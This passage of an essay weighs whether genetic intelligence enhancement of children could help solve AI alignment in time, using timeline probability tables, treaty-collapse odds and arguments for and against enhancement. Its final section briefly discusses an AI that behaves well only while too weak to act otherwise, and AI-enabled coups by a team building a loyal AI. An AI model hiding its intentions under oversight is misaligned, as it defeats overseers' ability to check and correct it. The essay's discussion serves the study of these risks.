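| Yearly chance of AGI | No AGI by year 40 | No AGI by year 50 | Gain if rescue is certain | Gain if rescue works 1 time in 10 |
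|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 44.6% | 36.4% | 8.2 points | 0.8 points |
| 5% | 12.9% | 7.7% | 5.2 points | 0.5 points |
| 10% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1.0 point | 0.1 points |
| 20% | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.01 points | 0.001 points |

Ten percent does not seem too pessimistic. The plan requires solving open problems in biology, and enough of the children would have to choose to work on alignment. They would then have to solve a problem that Benson-Tilsen himself has become pessimistic about. If the chance that AGI would kill everyone were only 50%, the gains would halve again.

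A small reduction in risk can still matter when everyone's life is at stake. Lowering the risk by half a percentage point would save about 40 million lives in expectation. But this is true of any intervention that lowers the risk that much, so the calculation doesn't show that enhancement is the best use of the money.

The yearly chance is the most important number in the table, and the rapid growth in Claude's share of Anthropic's research makes the lower rows more plausible. Benson-Tilsen argues that AI has gained most of its abilities by copying what humans wrote, and that faster coding does little for research that needs new ideas. A commenter replies that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and improves from its scores, can produce skills that the people who set the tasks never had. The commenter also notes that current models already produce strong technical results,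 which is a serious problem for the copying argument.

His case still has some force if timelines are short, though, because the yearly chance of AGI may not stay constant. Suppose AGI has a 20 percent chance of arriving in each of the next ten years, but if it hasn't arrived by then, research has stalled and the chance drops to 2 percent a year. The gain from a certain rescue in year 40 instead of year 50 is then 1.1 percentage points, about ninety times as much as if the chance stayed at 20 percent, so enhancement is partly a bet that AI progress will stall.

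If a treaty halting AI development had a 1 percent chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 67 percent chance of lasting 40 years. With a 5 percent yearly chance of collapse, that would fall to 13 percent. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, even though North Korea left in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later, but an AI treaty might not survive one such exception.

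Benson-Tilsen also regards a halt as a top priority, and asks what people would do with the time. He argues that achieving enhancement a year sooner is worth as much as making the halt last a year longer. That is right if enhancement is the only solution, but if there are others, a longer halt helps all of them.

### Why adult methods may be no faster

Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. Benson-Tilsen says he would probably join a Manhattan Project-scale effort to do this, but without such an effort he expects adult methods to take decades too.

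The difficulty is learning which treatments work. A volunteer might need a year or more after a treatment to develop new ways of thinking, and would give researchers only one data point. People also get better at IQ tests with practice, so a higher score might not be due to the treatment. Animal tests can show whether a treatment is safe, but not whether it would help someone do philosophy. If each round of development and testing took two years and a method needed ten rounds, the research would take 20 years, as long as raising a child to that age.

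Running many trials at once would save time, but it would require many volunteers and a lot of money, and few patients need a treatment that makes healthy people much more intelligent. Germline research, by contrast, already has a market because parents want to avoid passing on disease.

### Whether enhanced people would build dangerous AI sooner

Most intelligent people don't work on alignment, and enhanced people might not either. In *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), Benson-Tilsen collects arguments against human intelligence amplification, which he supports. He doesn't accept all of them, but some make him hesitate.

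Extra intelligence speeds up work that depends on new ideas more than it speeds up work that depends on money or persuasion. He therefore expects it to help blue-sky AI research especially. Such research needs little more than ordinary computers, so governments would find it harder to detect than a training run in a huge data centre. Smarter scientists would do much less to speed up AI regulation, because persuading legislators takes meetings, explanations and time.

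Clever people may also contribute less to alignment than to the rest of AI research. Researchers trying to make a model more capable can run an experiment and see whether it worked, and hundreds of teams can try different ideas at once. But there is little to test when the AI to be aligned doesn't exist yet, and researchers must understand why earlier ideas failed before proposing another.

Even speeding up AGI and alignment research equally would not help if alignment is already behind. Suppose AGI is 20 years away and a solution to alignment is 30 years away. If enhanced people double the speed of work on both, AGI arrives in 10 years and the solution in 15. AGI still comes first, and everyone has ten fewer years before it arrives. This is another reason Yudkowsky and Soares insist on a halt.

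One of Benson-Tilsen's main replies, in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), is the "reversal test", which Bostrom helped to develop. He argues that if more intelligence would increase the danger but less would not reduce it, today's level must happen to be the safest, which would be a strange coincidence. The test is useful against objections that rest only on a preference for the familiar, but it is weaker here because laws, schools and professions have adapted to people as they are, and a large change in either direction could disrupt them.

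He also suggests that smarter AI researchers would see the danger and stop. If many obviously more capable people warned against AGI, others would find it harder to keep building it. The evidence so far is discouraging. The Survival and Flourishing Fund points out that the heads of major AI companies and some of the most cited AI researchers signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but the companies kept building. A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's second essay says that millions of people have an IQ above 145 and almost none of them work on the danger.

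### Intelligence without better morals

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu warned in 2008 that cognitive enhancement could be disastrous unless people's moral character improved as well. Harm is easier to do than good, since one person can kill many others but can rarely save as many. Science keeps making more destructive weapons available to small groups, and enhancement would speed up science and increase the number of people able to use its results. Even if most of them were decent, a few who were not could cause a disaster.

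The risk of a catastrophe grows with the number of people able to cause one. Suppose one person in a million would do so if able to. If 10,000 people have the ability, the chance that at least one of them would use it is about 1 percent. If enhancement raises the number to a million, the chance is 63 percent. A moral enhancement that halved the share of dangerous people would lower the chance only to 39 percent. To bring it back to 1 percent, the moral enhancement would have to make dangerous people a hundred times rarer.

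Benson-Tilsen agrees that good outcomes are harder to produce than bad ones, but he draws the opposite conclusion, that extra intelligence should help most with the good ones. Companies may be able to build a dangerous AI with the intelligence they already have, but nobody yet knows how to build a safe one.

Which argument is better depends on whether people can already cause the harm. Enhancement adds little danger, and might provide a defence, if existing researchers are going to build a lethal AI anyway. But it could put a weapon that nobody can yet build within reach of somebody who would use it. Benson-Tilsen's argument therefore applies better to AI than to a threat such as engineered diseases. If a halt to AI development worked, Persson and Savulescu's warning would apply to AI as well, since an enhanced person might find a way to build a lethal AI in secret.

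In his second essay, Benson-Tilsen compares the danger to a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength without an adult's self-control. He answers that intelligence should improve wisdom and judgement, because they are partly intellectual skills. That is probably true of some mistakes, such as misreading a statistic. It is less convincing about cruelty or ambition, because clever people have often acted on both very effectively.

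One commenter on *New cause area* (2026), another of his essays, proposes offering free cognitive enhancement only to people who also accept moral enhancement. But the people Persson and Savulescu fear are the least likely to accept, and rich people could buy cognitive enhancement alone. Somebody would also have to decide what counts as moral improvement, and a government could easily define it as obedience.

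Large enhancements might also change people's values. Benson-Tilsen thinks the risk is greatest with brain emulation, because engineers would have to fill in many details of the brain by trial and error, including parts that matter for emotion. Enhanced children would at least grow up as humans, but they might have few equals to argue with, feel contempt for less intelligent adults, or become overconfident because they were usually cleverer than everyone around them.

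The argument that enhanced people would be "pre-aligned" is therefore strongest for modest gains. Yudkowsky and Soares call their proposal modest, but they also want people smarter than Einstein. If solving alignment takes someone 7 SD above the mean, experience with ordinary clever people is a poor guide to how that person would behave.

### A selected team or open access

Enhancing one selected team would need fewer people than offering enhancement to everyone, and it could start sooner if the method worked on adults. Yudkowsky and Soares's safeguards seem to assume such a team, since an institution can choose altruistic adults before enhancing them. If Benson-Tilsen is right that only germline engineering is likely to work, the institution could not select this way at the start, because it cannot choose altruistic embryos. It would have to select its researchers 20 years later from whichever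 children had grown up clever, kind and interested.

The team would also hold unusual power, because during a halt it would be learning how to build frontier AI while everyone else was forbidden to build it. If it succeeded, it could build an AI loyal to itself, which is the danger Davidson and his co-authors describe in their work on AI-enabled coups. Outsiders could not easily check the AI's design. The team would have been enhanced because ordinary researchers cannot tell a sound theory of alignment from a mistaken one, and they would be no better at spotting one meant to deceive them.

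Several teams, in different countries and under different governments, could check one another. That would be slower, and each extra team might leak a dangerous idea or break the halt, but it still seems much safer than trusting a single team.

Benson-Tilsen assumes open access instead. He thinks restricting enhancement to good people is largely infeasible and morally fraught. If only a small group had it, people with bad aims might capture it, or the group might come to ignore everyone else's interests. If enhancement were widely available, the majority would gain ability too and could keep restraining the minority with bad aims, as it does now.

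He concedes that open access may be harder to defend as a way to make AI safer, because nobody can then direct the extra intelligence towards alignment. Many enhanced people would go wherever pay and status were highest, which today often means AI companies. But he wants many people to be enhanced because alignment may also require patience, humility and creativity, which nobody knows how to enhance. If 1 in 100 enhanced people had the right mix of traits and interests, it would take 100,000 enhanced children to produce 1,000 researchers. At $100,000 per child, that would cost $10 billion, excluding IVF.

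Even with open access, enhancement would take time to reach everyone. Commenters on *New cause area* worry that rich parents would buy it first, and that countries with enhancement would look down on countries without it. Benson-Tilsen replies that enhanced children would vary so much, and come from such different backgrounds, that no clear line would separate them from others. That is true of today's embryo selection, but his own estimate makes it doubtful for germline engineering. With a 50-point gain, a randomly chosen unenhanced person would outscore a randomly chosen enhanced one only about once in 110 comparisons. Fukuyama and Mehlman feared a gap that large, and it could last a generation even if the price fell quickly, because adults could not change their own genes.

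Governments could reduce the gap by paying for the treatment from the start, or by allowing only small gains until most families had access. Small gains would be fairer and safer for the children, but of little use for solving alignment.

### Asking AI to do the research instead

Many AI researchers hope that AI will do much of the work on alignment. AI is available now, and people can run as many copies as they can afford. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this plan. They argue that an AI able to solve a problem that the best human researchers cannot would already be capable enough to be dangerous. Developers also have no correct answers to train it on and no reliable way to check its proposals.

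Supporters of the plan can reply that AI need not solve the whole problem at once. It could look for flaws in an existing model, test a repair and help design a slightly more capable successor, while people checked each step. This might work if the flaws appeared in tests before they became dangerous. It would fail if an AI behaved well only while it was too weak to do anything else, or if the steps came too quickly for anyone to check.

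Enhanced researchers would also be hard to check, although people have long experience of judging other people's motives, however imperfectly. But none exist yet, and even on an optimistic schedule the first would not start work until 2057.

A halt to AI development could still leave room for AI built narrowly for biotechnology, which Yudkowsky and Soares accept might speed up research on enhancement. If it cut the ten years of biology to two, the first enhanced researchers would turn 20 in 2049 instead of 2057, since they would still need two decades to grow up. A commenter on *New cause area* proposes aligning AI first and then using it to develop enhancement safely. That would be sensible if ordinary people and today's AI can solve alignment together, but enhancement would then come too late to help with alignment, the problem Yudkowsky and Soares want enhanced people to solve.

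Benson-Tilsen thinks an extra dollar now does more good supporting enhancement work or a ban on AGI research than funding more alignment research, though he admits this is controversial. The case for funding a ban is stronger than the case for funding enhancement, because enhancement takes decades and a ban could provide that time. Without a ban, AI will probably do much of the alignment research, whether or not it can be trusted to, because the enhanced researchers would still be children.
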